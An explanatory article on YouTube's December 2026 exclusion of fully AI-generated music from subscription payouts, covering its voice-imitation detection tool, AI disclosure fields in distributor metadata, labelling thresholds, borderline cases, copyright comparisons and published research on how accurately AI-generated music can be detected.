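# YouTube's December 2026 measures on AI music: subscription payouts and the detection of imitated singing voices

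## What YouTube announced and how music earns money there

On 4 December 2026 YouTube, Google's video and music service, announced that it was excluding music made entirely by artificial intelligence from its subscription payouts. The same day it began releasing a tool that searches the site for AI imitations of singers' voices. Waleed Diab, YouTube's global head of recorded music business development, described both changes in a blog post, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026). He added that YouTube is also recommending low-quality AI music less often.

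The payout change applies to fully AI-generated tracks. A track counts as fully AI-generated if a generative model produced all of its finished sound, even if a person wrote and refined the prompts. A partly AI-generated track, such as one with a real singer over generated strings, keeps its subscription income.

The voice tool, vocal likeness detection, scans YouTube for AI-generated audio that simulates the singing voices of participating artists, who have opted in directly or through a representative. When it finds a match, the artist can leave the upload up or ask YouTube to remove it. GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026) uses two cases to show how this tool differs from the payout rule. A fully generated instrumental loses its subscription income even though it imitates nobody's voice. A partly generated song may contain a recognisable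 imitation that the singer wants taken down, but the payout rule does not apply to it.

YouTube's announcement is vaguest about recommendations. The company says it wants to "reduce the spread of low quality tracks generated by AI" (Stereogum, *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music*, 2026) and connect fans with "high-quality music made by humans" (Hutchinson, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, 2026). Neither phrase includes a test of quality. Other coverage places the first phrase under recommendations, but Stereogum combines it with the payout rule, as if YouTube were withholding money from bad tracks. Quality affects how often YouTube suggests a track, while eligibility for payouts depends only on where the sound came from. Diab told the trade magazine Billboard that even a fully AI-generated song can appear on playlists compiled by YouTube Music's editors if it does something creatively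 new with the format (Houghton, *YouTube Cuts AI Music Royalties, Adds Voice Clone Detector*, 2026). YouTube's editors could therefore put such a song on a playlist for subscribers, and its uploader would still get none of the subscribers' money.

### What had started by early December

Press reports disagree about whether the payments have stopped. Diab wrote that YouTube is "currently rolling out" the payout change and "starting to roll out" the voice tool. Two days later, Constantin (2026), in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*, wrote that YouTube had already stopped paying. The A.V. Club's *YouTube is reportedly about to demonetize AI-generated music*, citing a report in Variety, said the official move was expected the following Monday, 7 December. Some of the confusion may come from YouTube itself, because the one-line description attached to Diab's post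 says in the present tense that YouTube "excludes fully AI tracks from subscription payouts".

The body of the post is the better source because it comes from the company itself and is more exact. Read literally, it means some fully AI-generated tracks may already have lost their subscription payouts while others had not yet.

YouTube's work on recommendations began before the announcement. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reports that YouTube "has been reducing" the distribution of low-quality AI music on both YouTube and YouTube Music. YouTube Music has also labeled songs with substantial AI involvement since October 2026. The voice tool is the newest measure, though it extends a tool that YouTube launched in October 2025 to find AI-generated videos of a person's face. *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*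 (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that YouTube has since opened the face tool to all eligible creators aged 18 and over.

### How a recording gets onto YouTube

Most commercial music reaches YouTube from a record label, or from a distributor working for labels and artists, which sends the audio file with data on its title, performers and owners. TuneCore, which belongs to the French company Believe, is a distributor for musicians who release their own work. This delivery can also include a disclosure of how the makers used AI in the recording. According to GeekRadar, the disclosure can be made in the delivery data, in a spreadsheet template, or in YouTube Studio, the site's control panel for uploaders.

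The other way to get music onto YouTube is an ordinary upload. Anyone with an account can post a video without a distributor reviewing it first, and the soundtrack may be a cover version, someone else's recording or an AI-generated song.

Both routes now carry music made by generators such as Suno, Udio and Google's own Lyria. A user types a request, say for a slow country ballad with a female voice, and gets back a finished recording with singing and instruments. Developers have trained the underlying model on a large body of recorded music until its output has the same patterns, such as how drums repeat, how a voice holds a vowel and where a chorus comes back. Nobody sings or plays to make the new track. A musician may spend weeks on one song, while a person with a generator can make dozens in a day, and software can even automate the typing. Houghton describes the material behind YouTube's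 decision as "one-click and bot-generated uploads".

YouTube handles unwanted uploads with Content ID, a system it built nearly 20 years ago. A rights holder registers a recording by giving YouTube a reference copy. Software reduces the copy to a compact description of its sound, usually called a fingerprint, and compares new uploads against it. If part of an upload matches, the rights holder can block the video, leave it up and track its audience, or collect the advertising money it earns.

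Diab presents vocal likeness detection as a continuation of that idea, but Content ID could not do the new job. An AI imitation of a singer may have a new tune and new words, and so not copy any registered recording. The software has to recognise the voice instead. Flynn reports that artists cannot yet earn money from the imitations the new tool finds, although they can from Content ID matches. Diab explained that "the first thing you need to do is provide control and choice", and said other opportunities might follow.

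### Advertising revenue and subscription payouts

YouTube pays rights holders. For a recording, the rights holder is usually a label or a self-releasing artist paid through a distributor. A performer signed to a label receives the share set by their contract. The song itself has separate owners, normally the songwriters and their publishers. Diab writes that subscription money "should benefit the people who make the music", many of whom receive it only through a company.

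Music on YouTube earns money from advertisements and subscriptions. Advertisers pay for the advertisements shown to people who use YouTube for free. Subscribers to YouTube Music or YouTube Premium pay a fee and hear music without advertisements, so their listening brings in no advertising money. Instead, YouTube sets aside part of their fees for music rights holders. This money is the subscription pool, and each rights holder's share is a subscription payout.

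Diab's case for treating the two incomes differently rests mainly on the pool being shared. He told Axios that fully AI-generated music can potentially earn advertising revenue but cannot draw on the shared pool that pays human artists. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes streaming royalties in general as a finite pool that services distribute by play counts. Paying one track from such a pool leaves less for the others, whereas an advertisement shown with a generated song generates its own revenue. A human artist still loses a chance to earn advertising revenue when a listener plays a generated song instead of theirs, but this loss is indirect and falls on whichever track the listener would otherwise have chosen.

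Suppose a fully AI-generated song has 1,000 plays in a month, 600 by people who see advertisements and 400 by subscribers. Once the change is complete, its uploader may still receive a share of the advertising revenue from the 600 plays but will earn nothing from the 400 subscriber plays.

Uploaders earn advertising money through the YouTube Partner Program, and Houghton notes that they must comply with its rules, which bar mass-produced, generic, repetitive or manipulative content. A channel that posts hundreds of near-identical generated tracks could therefore lose both subscription and advertising income. The A.V. Club was still unsure on 5 December whether AI songs could earn advertising money at all, but Flynn, Stereogum and Houghton all report that they can.

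### The sums involved

YouTube Music and YouTube Premium together passed 150 million subscribers worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to Keys (2026) in *YouTube ad revenue grows, but slows, during Alphabet's Q3*. That count includes people on free trials. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *YouTube hat nun 150 Millionen zahlende Nutzer:innen*, takes the same number from the quarterly report of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but the headline wrongly calls them all paying users. In October 2025, YouTube's *$8 Billion* (2025) put the figure at over 125 million.

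The $8 billion in that title is what YouTube paid the music industry between July 2024 and June 2025. Lyor Cohen, YouTube's global head of music, first gave the figure in October 2025 and repeated it in a March 2026 letter to music partners, *The right side of history* (2026). Coverage in December 2026 still relied on it. YouTube had announced $4 billion in 2021, and its *$6 billion paid to the music industry in 12 months* (2022) reported over $6 billion for the year to June 2022. Growth then slowed, as the first $2 billion increase took about a year and the next took three.

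More recently, Warner Music Group, one large recipient, attributed 14% of its $7.437 billion revenue to YouTube in the year to September 2026, up from 12% the year before. Boles (2026), in *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026*, cites Music Business Worldwide's estimate that this was about $1.04 billion, some 29% more than a year earlier. Warner rounds its percentages and does not publish the dollar amount, but even 13.5%, the lowest share that rounds to 14%, would be just over $1 billion. If other companies saw similar growth, YouTube's total for the year to June 2026 was well above $8 billion, though this cannot be confirmed from Warner's accounts alone.

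The new rule affects only the subscription pool, and none of these payment figures shows how large that pool is. Cohen's $8 billion combines advertising and subscriptions, as Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube’s ‘twin engine of ads and subscriptions is firing on all cylinders’* (2025) makes explicit. Houghton calls the whole sum YouTube's "royalty pool", which could lead readers to think that AI tracks had been drawing on all of it.

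### Why YouTube says it acted

Diab explained the motive most fully in a Financial Times interview, which Constantin summarises. He said YouTube had seen a "huge influx" of "low-effort music" that was "pulling market share and money away from human artists". He also said the financial effect on artists so far was not significant, and he declined to say how much AI music is on YouTube.

The two statements are compatible, because many uploads can attract very little listening and a small loss can be growing quickly. But they limit how much artists should expect to gain from the change. If AI tracks had taken only an insignificant amount out of the subscription pool, excluding them can return only that amount. By Diab's account, the rule is a precaution against a larger loss later. Without figures for how much AI music there is or how much people listen to it, nobody outside the company can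 judge how near that loss is.

The rule also doesn't match Diab's complaint, which was about low effort. It excludes tracks by origin, so it covers a song that someone refined over fifty prompts as well as one that a bot produced in bulk, while a careless, partly generated track stays eligible. A company can at least try to define and detect origin, whereas a rule about effort would require YouTube's staff or software to judge how hard a musician had worked. That may be why YouTube left quality to its recommendation system, though Diab has not given this as a reason.

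He told Axios that YouTube had stopped short of a ban because the service grew through material from its users, which makes it reluctant to exclude whole categories that might find an audience. Its philosophy, in his words, is "to provide guardrails while allowing potentially new things to grow". He added that musicians who use Lyria or another AI product to assist their work should still be able to earn money and appear in recommendations.

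Google has a stake in that position because it makes Lyria, and a rule against every use of AI would penalise its own customers. But music executives had lobbied for the exclusion for months, and Hutchinson observes that YouTube needs good relations with the industry to remain a main place for promoting music. Excluding fully AI-generated tracks from one source of income while leaving them online partly serves both interests. Those interests would explain the policy on their own, though Diab's stated reasons may also be true.

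### What YouTube left unsaid

Diab devotes two sentences to payouts and does not say when the exclusion will be complete or whether it applies to plays that subscribers had already made. According to GeekRadar, the effect on individual royalty statements is still unclear, and YouTube has set no date for full access to the voice tool.

YouTube has also not published figures for how often it misidentifies AI tracks, or how often its voice tool makes wrong matches or misses imitations. According to the Financial Times, YouTube identifies fully AI-generated tracks with its own technology, disclosures, and watermarks, which are inaudible signals that a generator puts into its output so that software can recognise it later. Any such method will make two kinds of mistakes. If YouTube flagged a human recording as AI (a false positive), the musician would lose subscription income. If it missed an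 AI track (a false negative), the uploader would continue to receive money from the subscription pool.

Musicians whose tracks are wrongly flagged would want to know how to contest the decision, but GeekRadar found no timetable for royalty appeals in the announcement. It also pointed out that a producer reading a royalty statement needs to know which recording YouTube reclassified and why. Without that information, a wrongly excluded track might look to the producer like one that subscribers had stopped playing.

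The payout passage also doesn't define "fully AI". Hutchinson expected the change to raise questions about where YouTube draws the line. YouTube gives a definition in its instructions to the labels and distributors that deliver music to it, and a musician who wants to know whether a track still qualifies has to start there.

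## Deciding whether a track is fully AI-generated

YouTube asks labels and distributors to classify each recording they deliver as fully generated, partly generated, or free of generative material. In the examples GeekRadar reports from YouTube's instructions, a song made entirely by a generator is fully generated, however many prompts went into it, and a track with human singing over generated strings is partly generated. The third category covers recordings on which software did only routine work, such as standard pitch correction of a few sung notes, or automated mastering, which sets the loudness and tone of a finished mix.

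A track's category depends on what the software contributed to the sound. Pitch correction changes the notes in a recorded vocal, whereas a generator asked for a bass part creates a new performance. Whether a program technically uses AI doesn't matter, since many mastering services rely on machine learning but only process an existing recording.

According to GeekRadar, YouTube treats a music video with generated pictures and entirely human-performed audio as partly generated, so a viewer may see an AI disclosure on a song that people sang and played throughout. By the same reasoning, a video that sets a fully generated song to filmed footage would also be partly generated. Diab wrote that YouTube is excluding "tracks that are fully AI", which suggests that the payout depends on the recording rather than the pictures, but neither he nor GeekRadar discusses a fully generated song set to filmed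 footage.

### Filling in the declaration

A musician who releases music through a distributor normally answers the AI questions on the distributor's upload form. The *AI music distribution policy* of LabelGrid, a distributor, lists four possible answers: no AI, minor assistance, AI-generated material portions, and entirely AI-generated. The musician answers separately for the recording and the composition (melody, structure and lyrics), and the cover art has its own setting. LabelGrid then sends the answers to the streaming services with the rest of the release's data, and the musician files nothing with YouTube directly.

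The route by which the declaration then reaches YouTube depends on how the company delivers its catalogue. Companies with large catalogues usually use a delivery feed, which sends machine-readable messages along with the audio files. Others use the spreadsheet template or YouTube Studio.

Ordinary uploaders also use Studio, but they answer a simpler question. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, they choose Yes or No under "AI use" in the "Attributes" section during the upload. Yes covers material that AI fully or partially created or altered. A Yes is enough for YouTube to attach a label, but it can't show whether a song is fully generated, so YouTube would need other evidence to decide on a payout.

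A blank field does not count as a declaration that a recording is human-made. GeekRadar reports that YouTube can classify a track itself when the partner gives no answer, and can add its own signals to the answers it does receive. Two companies could also deliver the same recording with different AI declarations. YouTube would then have to decide which to believe, because it creates only one entry for each ISRC, the standard code that identifies a sound recording.

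### The DDEX fields

The messages in a delivery feed follow a common format so that a distributor can describe a release once for every service. DDEX, a standards organisation, publishes the format, which is called Electronic Release Notification (ERN). An ERN message lists the recordings in a release, the people who contributed to them, and the terms on which a service may offer them.

Version 4.3.2 of ERN added fields for generative AI. Sound Credit, which sells software for music credits, describes the main one, ContainsAI, as a flag on each recording with three possible values: All, Partly or None. A sender can set the same flag on a whole release, an image, a video or a text. The sender can also set a value for each contributor in the AiContribution field. If AI performed a part alone, the sender enters the fixed value GenerativeAI in the SpecialContributor field instead of a reference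 to a person.

If a song had a human singer, a human guitarist and AI-generated strings, the distributor would set ContainsAI to Partly for the recording and AiContribution to None for the singer and the guitarist. The entry for the strings would have GenerativeAI in place of a violinist's details. A service receiving the message could then tell which part of the recording was AI-generated, provided the distributor had filled in every entry.

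The values have to agree with each other. If ContainsAI is None, no contributor may have a value of Partly or All. If it is All, the sender may list only generative AI contributors. When a person wrote the words to a generated song, listing the lyricist as a contributor to the recording would therefore rule out All. The distributor would have to choose Partly or leave the lyricist out of that list, even if YouTube regarded the recording as fully generated.

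Converting the upload form into a DDEX message can also make an answer less precise. LabelGrid's four answers have to fit into three DDEX values, and *Referensi XML*, the Indonesian version of LabelGrid's technical guide, shows that "minor assistance" becomes Partly. A musician who chose that answer because of automated mastering would be declaring generative material, even though such mastering doesn't count as generative under YouTube's guidance. The mistake wouldn't reduce subscription income, since partly generated tracks still earn it, but it might lead YouTube to label the song.

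DDEX describes the signal as very simple "for now" and is still discussing how to extend it. "Partly" can cover a track with one generated cymbal crash or a generated song with one human backing singer. For YouTube's payout rule, the breadth of "Partly" matters less than its boundary with "All", because tracks in the "All" category receive no payout.

Distributors also need to check that YouTube can read the fields in the messages they send. YouTube's general guide to the feed lists ERN versions 3.4 to 3.8 and 4.3 as supported, but doesn't mention 4.3.2 or any AI field. GeekRadar reports that partners can declare AI use in their delivery data, so YouTube may accept the newer fields but not have updated the guide. A distributor still sending an older version would have to use the spreadsheet or Studio.

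### From disclosure to labels

YouTube first required AI disclosures because of realistic video. Axios' *YouTube to require creators to disclose use of generative AI* reported the plan in November 2023. At the time, the company worried that viewers might take fictional scenes for real. On 18 March 2024, YouTube added disclosure questions about real people, places and events to its upload process, according to Android Central's *YouTube details its AI and 'synthetic' content disclosure*.

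A rule about realism is hard to apply to music, because a generated pop song doesn't depict an event that never happened. In an earlier version of the rule, YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, the main list of things to disclose had three items, none of them music. The current list adds a fourth, using AI to create music that is the main focus of a video. That clearly covers a song uploaded with a still picture. It's less clear whether creators must disclose quiet generated music behind a cookery lesson, because YouTube limits the main rule to music that is the focus but also gives "AI-generated music", without any limit, as an example of what they must disclose.

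Creators do not have to disclose audio repair, effects on audio they have already recorded, or a clone of their own voice used for voiceovers and dubs. The voice exemption does not cover singing, so a singer who generates a new song in their own cloned voice would still have to disclose it. Creators who consistently fail to disclose risk a label applied by YouTube's staff, removal of the content, or suspension from the YouTube Partner Program.

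In May 2026 YouTube stopped relying only on creators to disclose AI use. *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (YouTube, 2026) announced that YouTube would automatically label a video if the creator had not answered the disclosure question and its systems detected significant photorealistic AI use. A creator who disagrees can usually change the disclosure in YouTube Studio. The label is permanent if the video was made with one of YouTube's own AI tools or carries C2PA metadata (a record of how a file was made) showing that it is entirely AI-generated. Creators also can no longer change labels that YouTube applied after a manual review.

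YouTube assured creators in May that a label alone would not affect recommendations or eligibility to earn money, and its help page for uploaders makes a similar promise about disclosure. The December rule can be reconciled with the wording about labels, because YouTube removes the subscription payout when it classifies a track as fully AI-generated. The distinction makes little difference to a distributor, since accurately declaring a fully generated track now gives YouTube the information it needs to stop paying for it. The uploader of such a track therefore has a financial reason to answer Partly or None.

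YouTube Music began labelling AI-generated songs on 14 October 2026. YouTube describes the labelled songs as "created primarily using generative AI", for instance where a model made the composition and vocals (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*). YouTube said it would identify these songs with its own tools and help from music partners, and would extend the labels to the main YouTube app.

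YouTube's October label applies to "primarily" AI-generated songs, a lower threshold than the "fully" generated standard for losing subscription payouts. If a producer generates a song and its lead vocal but records their own guitar solo, the song matches YouTube's example for the label. It keeps its subscription payout because the human performance makes it only partly generated. A fully generated track should also have the label, so listeners can't tell from the label whether any of their subscription money goes to the uploader.

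Listeners can't tell from the label's explanation whether a track is fully AI-generated. According to *Hate AI songs?* (McNeal, 2026), a listener who taps the label may read "This audio was altered or fully generated using AI", which fits a partly generated song as well as a fully generated one. McNeal also says that songs with minimal AI use may have no label. YouTube has given no percentage or other measure for "primarily", and Flynn describes the same labels as marking songs in which AI played a "significant" role, which could be a lower threshold.

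Record companies define "AI-Generated" broadly in their own labels. IFPI, which represents more than 8,000 record companies worldwide, reserves the term for recordings in which AI made all or the primary portion of the creative elements. IMPALA's *MUSIC COMMUNITY INTRODUCES NEW LABELLING PROGRAMME TO DISTINGUISH GENERATIVE AI* says that a generated lead vocal or a generated key instrumental performance is enough on its own for that label. The milder label, "AI-Assisted", applies only if humans performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments. Many recordings that the industry would call AI-Generated therefore count as only partly generated under YouTube's payout rule.

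### Hard cases

Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes lyrics, uses Suno to turn them into songs, and releases the songs as Xania Monet. If Suno produces all the singing and instruments on a recording, YouTube's test points to a fully generated track, because her lyrics are part of the instructions to the generator and she performs nothing that a listener hears. She has a stronger case for payment than someone who typed "sad soul ballad", because she wrote the lyrics, but YouTube's test doesn't take that into account. Other companies would treat the track differently. *AI Music*, a policy from the distributor Identity Music, classes a release as fully generated only if prompting produced the music, lyrics and other elements without significant human composition. Jones could reasonably tell such a distributor that her song was only partly generated, and YouTube could still exclude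 it.

A cover whose sound comes entirely from a generator is a fully generated recording, even though a person wrote both the tune and the words. Diab does not say what happens to the songwriters, who may have had nothing to do with the AI version. If YouTube excludes the recording's owner but still pays the songwriters, the person who used the generator loses the money. If it withholds both payments, the songwriters lose money too, although the measure is meant to protect human writers.

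PBS's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* reports that an Australian producer used AI-generated vocals and drums in a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" that reached number two on an Australian chart in May 2026. Whether the track is fully AI-generated depends on the other instruments. If the producer played or programmed them, the track is only partly generated and can stay in YouTube's subscription pool. ARIA, which runs the charts, now requires humans to have written the song and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments. A recording with a generated lead vocal fails that test even if humans play every instrument.

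A track with any generated voice over human instruments also counts as partly generated. YouTube's example is the reverse, a singer over generated strings, but the definition covers both. Identity Music classifies original beats or melodies with AI vocals the same way, though it won't register such tracks with Content ID. Whether the October label would apply is harder to predict, because YouTube's example combines generated vocals with a generated composition and doesn't cover generated vocals alone. Voice conversion is less settled, and none of the examples GeekRadar reports covers it. In this technique, a person sings and software replaces the sound of their voice with another, so the timing and phrasing are human but the audible voice is synthetic.

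Generated parts rearranged by hand may be the hardest case. A producer might generate thirty short recordings of drums, bass and piano, cut them up, and spend a week building a song from the pieces. Nobody performed any of the sounds, which suggests a fully generated track. But YouTube's example is a finished track produced entirely by a generator, and here the producer assembled the song. ONErpm, another distributor, would call the song partly generated, because its category includes AI-made parts that an artist edits, selects or arranges. It uses "fully AI-generated" only for tracks made mainly through prompts with minimal further artistic input. This definition depends on how much a person contributed, so it could classify a track differently from one based on where the sounds came from.

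A generated track with an added human vocal is simpler to classify in principle. If a real singer performs the lead over generated backing, the recording is partly generated. But the examples GeekRadar reports set no minimum length, volume or importance for the human part, so someone could record a single shout over each of a hundred generated songs and declare them all partly generated. The payout rule would need some minimum to stop this, and any minimum would create new borderline cases, because the importance of a quiet spoken line, for example, can vary from song to song.

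### Comparison with copyright

The US Copyright Office also has to separate human work from generated material, and it asks who controlled the creative expression. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to claim authorship of the output. It reached the same conclusion about repeated prompting, which it compared to rolling dice again, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them.

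The Office and YouTube agree on this point, and a song refined over many prompts fails both tests. They differ over human contributions other than prompts. The Office accepts that people can own the copyright in their own writing when it remains perceptible in a generated work, and in a sufficiently creative selection or arrangement of generated pieces. Jones could therefore own the copyright in her lyrics even if YouTube classed the recording as fully generated. The producer with thirty generated fragments might own the copyright in the arrangement, but not in the fragments.

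The courts have confirmed that copyright requires a human author but have not settled how much human work is enough. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in March 2025 that a machine could not be the author of a picture, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author, so the judges did not have to decide whether skilled prompting could make a person the author. Jason Allen put that question to a federal court in Colorado in 2024, after the Copyright Office refused to register an image for which he said he had written more than 600 prompts.

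YouTube's payouts depend on its contracts with labels and distributors, so even a clear court ruling on copyright would not decide them. The contracts can cover a recording that copyright does not protect, or exclude one that contains protected lyrics. A copyright registration would show that the Copyright Office accepted some human contribution, but not that a person performed any of the sound.

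Records from the making of a song would be better evidence. Musicians usually record and edit in a digital audio workstation, a program that stores a song's separate parts and the changes made to them. Venable (2026), a US law firm, discusses having this software record the contributors and AI models used during the work, so that nobody has to reconstruct the history later. DDEX already has a separate standard for sharing information from studio sessions. A singer whose voice YouTube mistook for AI could provide the original takes, and a producer could show which instruments they had played. Diab has not said whether YouTube would accept such evidence. Uploaders who want to pass off a generated song as human have no reason to supply it, so YouTube must look for signs of AI in the recording itself.

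## Finding AI tracks that nobody declared

YouTube identifies AI music using disclosures, watermarks and its own detection technology, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. It has not published how it detects AI music or how accurate its detection is. Other researchers have published their methods and accuracy, including failures. Much of this work comes from Deezer, a French streaming service that tags AI tracks in its catalogue.

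Disclosures are most reliable when an uploader declares a track fully generated, because that answer costs them money. Spotify's AI credits also depend on what artists choose to declare, and the company has acknowledged that a missing credit doesn't rule out AI, Music Business Worldwide reported.

### Watermarks

A watermark doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty, because the generator adds it before the user receives the file. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, extended the company's SynthID watermark to audio in November 2023 for music made with Lyria. The software converts the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment, makes changes to it that are too small to hear, and turns it back into sound. Google's detector can later search an upload for the pattern of those changes, which Google designed to survive common processing such as MP3 compression.

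A song from a generator that doesn't use SynthID contains no SynthID pattern, so the detector can't distinguish it from a human recording. Other developers may add their own watermarks, but YouTube could read one only if its developer shared a way to detect it. Constantin doesn't name the watermarks YouTube checks. If SynthID is the main one, YouTube will find undeclared Lyria tracks more reliably than undeclared tracks made with competitors' generators.

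A watermark doesn't show that a track is fully AI-generated. If a singer records over strings made with Lyria, the file may contain a SynthID watermark, but the track is only partly generated and keeps its payout. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) suggests that requiring AI companies to watermark their output could stop most ordinary users from spreading unlicensed generated music, but it notes that watermarking has its own flaws.

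### The traces a generator leaves

When a track has no disclosure or watermark, YouTube has to rely mainly on the sound. In many generators, one model produces a compressed description of the music, and a second model, the decoder, expands it into a full waveform with tens of thousands of values per second. This expansion leaves regular traces in the frequencies, whatever the song.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by the Deezer team, explains where these traces come from. A typical decoder expands the description in several stages, known as deconvolutions. Each stage inserts zeros between the values it receives, then smooths the result with a short filter. Inserting zeros repeats the signal's frequency spectrum at regular intervals. The values inside a decoder usually have a nonzero average, which produces a strong peak at 0 hertz, and the repetition copies that peak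 to higher frequencies.

If a stage receives f values per second and multiplies the rate by k, peaks appear at 0, f, 2f and so on, up to half the new rate. An eightfold increase, for example, produces five peaks, at 0, f, 2f, 3f and 4f. The smoothing filter is too short to remove them all, and later stages copy whatever remains.

Some music generators use the decoder from Encodec, an audio compressor. The decoder has four stages, which multiply the number of values per second by 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 altogether. In the version for audio with 48,000 samples per second, the compressed description has 150 values per second, so the theory predicts 161 peaks, one every 150 hertz from 0 to 24,000.

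A held note also produces evenly spaced frequencies, but notes change during a song while the decoder's peaks stay at the same frequencies. Averaging the spectrum over several minutes smooths out the melody and makes the peaks easier to measure.

The position of the peaks depends on the decoder's design, not on the songs it was trained on. The Deezer team trained one design four times on three music collections, using one collection twice with different random starting points. The peaks appeared in the same places every time. A detector may therefore still recognise a generator after its developer retrains it on new music, but a new decoder design can move the peaks.

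### Training a detector

The detector needs a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to separate two groups. The one in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* uses the track's averaged spectrum, normally between 5,000 and 16,000 hertz. It subtracts the smooth background, multiplies what is left at each frequency by a learned weight, and adds up the results. If the total is high enough, it labels the track as AI. The classifier has about 10,000 adjustable values, compared with 20 million in a neural network that scored about as well. Deezer's head of research told TechRadar that "plain signal processing and mathematical tools" were enough to detect most generators.

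In a test on songs from Suno and Udio, this classifier correctly recognised 99.97% of human recordings and every track from the two versions it had trained on. Among versions missing from its training, it caught nearly every track from two older Suno versions but only 39.83% from Udio 32. The team suspected that Udio had changed its decoder between versions.

The choice of examples matters as much as the classifier. If most of the human examples are classical and most of the AI examples are pop, a program can score well by learning to recognise classical music. Afchar and colleagues avoided this by using the same songs for both groups. They took 25,000 recordings from the Free Music Archive, an open collection, and made nine copies of each by compressing it and rebuilding it with a decoder. The copies had the same tunes, players and file quality as the originals, so only the decoder's traces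 could distinguish them. The best version of the classifier was right 99.8% of the time on snippets shorter than a second. It also recognised 99.9% of snippets from MusicGen, a full music generator that uses one of the same decoders.

A payout rule based on this method could wrongly treat human recordings as AI music. The classifier's "AI" training examples were all human performances that had passed through a decoder, so it learned to detect traces of the decoder rather than the absence of musicians. Other software could leave similar traces in a human recording. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* that a program for separating vocals from their backing may do this, although it didn't seem to affect their own experiment. Producers use such programs to restore and remix old recordings, so a restored album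 could plausibly be flagged as AI.

An earlier project, *SONICS* (Rahman, Paul and colleagues, 2024), trained detectors on finished songs instead. The team collected 49,074 songs from Suno and Udio and 48,090 human songs from YouTube. Their own neural network reached an F1 score of 0.97 when it analysed two minutes of each song, and 0.80 with five seconds. F1 accounts for both missed AI tracks and human songs wrongly flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Three human listeners scored 0.71 on 25-second clips.

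*SONICS* is now mainly of historical interest. Suno has since released newer versions, and *Melody or Machine* (2025) criticises the collection for containing only English songs, mostly with male singers. Its audio is sampled 16,000 times per second, so it contains nothing above 8,000 hertz and lacks much of the range that Deezer's classifier normally uses.

### Tests on unfamiliar music

High scores usually come from testing a detector on music similar to its training examples. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors using 361,166 tracks, including output from ten generators. When the test songs came from the same sources as the training songs, the five best detectors had a balanced accuracy between 99.5% and 99.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI tracks caught and the share of human tracks cleared. Deezer's published method scored 97.6%.

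Two commercial products did worse. Ircam Amplify caught 71.1% of AI tracks, while Resemble AI, which is better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of human ones. The fact that a company sells AI music detection is therefore little evidence that its product works well.

Liu and colleagues also tested their trained detectors on 8,672 human tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010. No modern generator existed then, so every flag was a false positive. Deezer's method flagged 5.6% of the tracks and the best neural network 20.2%. Another flagged 24.2%, and each of the remaining detectors flagged more than 40%, including some that had been almost perfect in the main test. They had probably learned peculiarities of the human songs in their training set, the problem Afchar and colleagues had tried to avoid. This is the most worrying result for older music, although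 the detectors analysed only ten seconds of each track, and longer excerpts generally improved results elsewhere in the study.

*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) found a similar gap between two groups of human recordings. The public version of Deezer's method wrongly flagged 2% of recordings from the Free Music Archive and 21.1% of a set of difficult recordings from the web. The second figure is imprecise because it works out to eight of only 38 recordings. Oh also notes that Deezer uses a different detector in its own service. Still, the gap suggests that a low average error rate can hide a high one for particular kinds of music. A musician who records every album with the same equipment and software could have many tracks wrongly flagged at once.

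The best detector in *ArtifactBench* caught 86.5% of AI tracks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of human ones. Oh built both the benchmark and the detector, which is described in *ArtifactNet* (2026), so a test by someone else would be more persuasive. On the same songs, the neural network from *SONICS* tended to give human recordings higher AI scores than generated ones, although it had scored almost perfectly on its own collection.

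### New generators and compressed audio

When detectors fail on new generators, they mostly do so by mistaking AI tracks for human ones. Afchar and colleagues found that their classifier labelled a track human by default when it found no familiar trace. After training on one family of decoders, it detected almost nothing from most others. The best detectors in *MUSEBENCH* did better, often keeping a balanced accuracy above 95% when the researchers left one generator out of the training. Their training covered nine other generators, some of which shared training data with the missing one.

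A service therefore has to keep its detector up to date. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues write in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) that broad coverage requires retraining, because each decoder design leaves its own traces. Their small detector took less than five minutes to train on an ordinary graphics card. Collecting enough songs from a new generator would probably take longer, and until YouTube had done so, uploaders using that generator might keep receiving subscription payouts.

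Compression can also hide the traces because it discards faint details of the sound. After heavy compression, the first Deezer detector caught only 0.8% of AI samples from one decoder, down from 99.7%, though it still correctly identified 99.7% of human recordings. Afchar and colleagues partly solved this problem by training on altered examples, which restored high accuracy. In *MUSEBENCH*, four detectors missed fewer than 1% of AI tracks after MP3 compression, but one of the commercial products missed more than 60%.

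Other edits move the peaks instead of hiding them. Dugelay and colleagues designed a detector that can recognise the whole pattern after it has moved. On tracks from one recent version of Suno that had been altered this way, it raised the F1 score from 0.675 to 0.986, but they tested only one kind of edit thoroughly.

AI music is harder to detect when people speak over it. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) used 40 hours of television recordings. Detectors that were almost perfect on clean music gave many AI and human pieces similar scores when the music came from real broadcasts. YouTube would face the same difficulty with a generated song playing quietly behind a cooking lesson, but less often with the clean files that distributors deliver.

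### Recordings with human and generated parts

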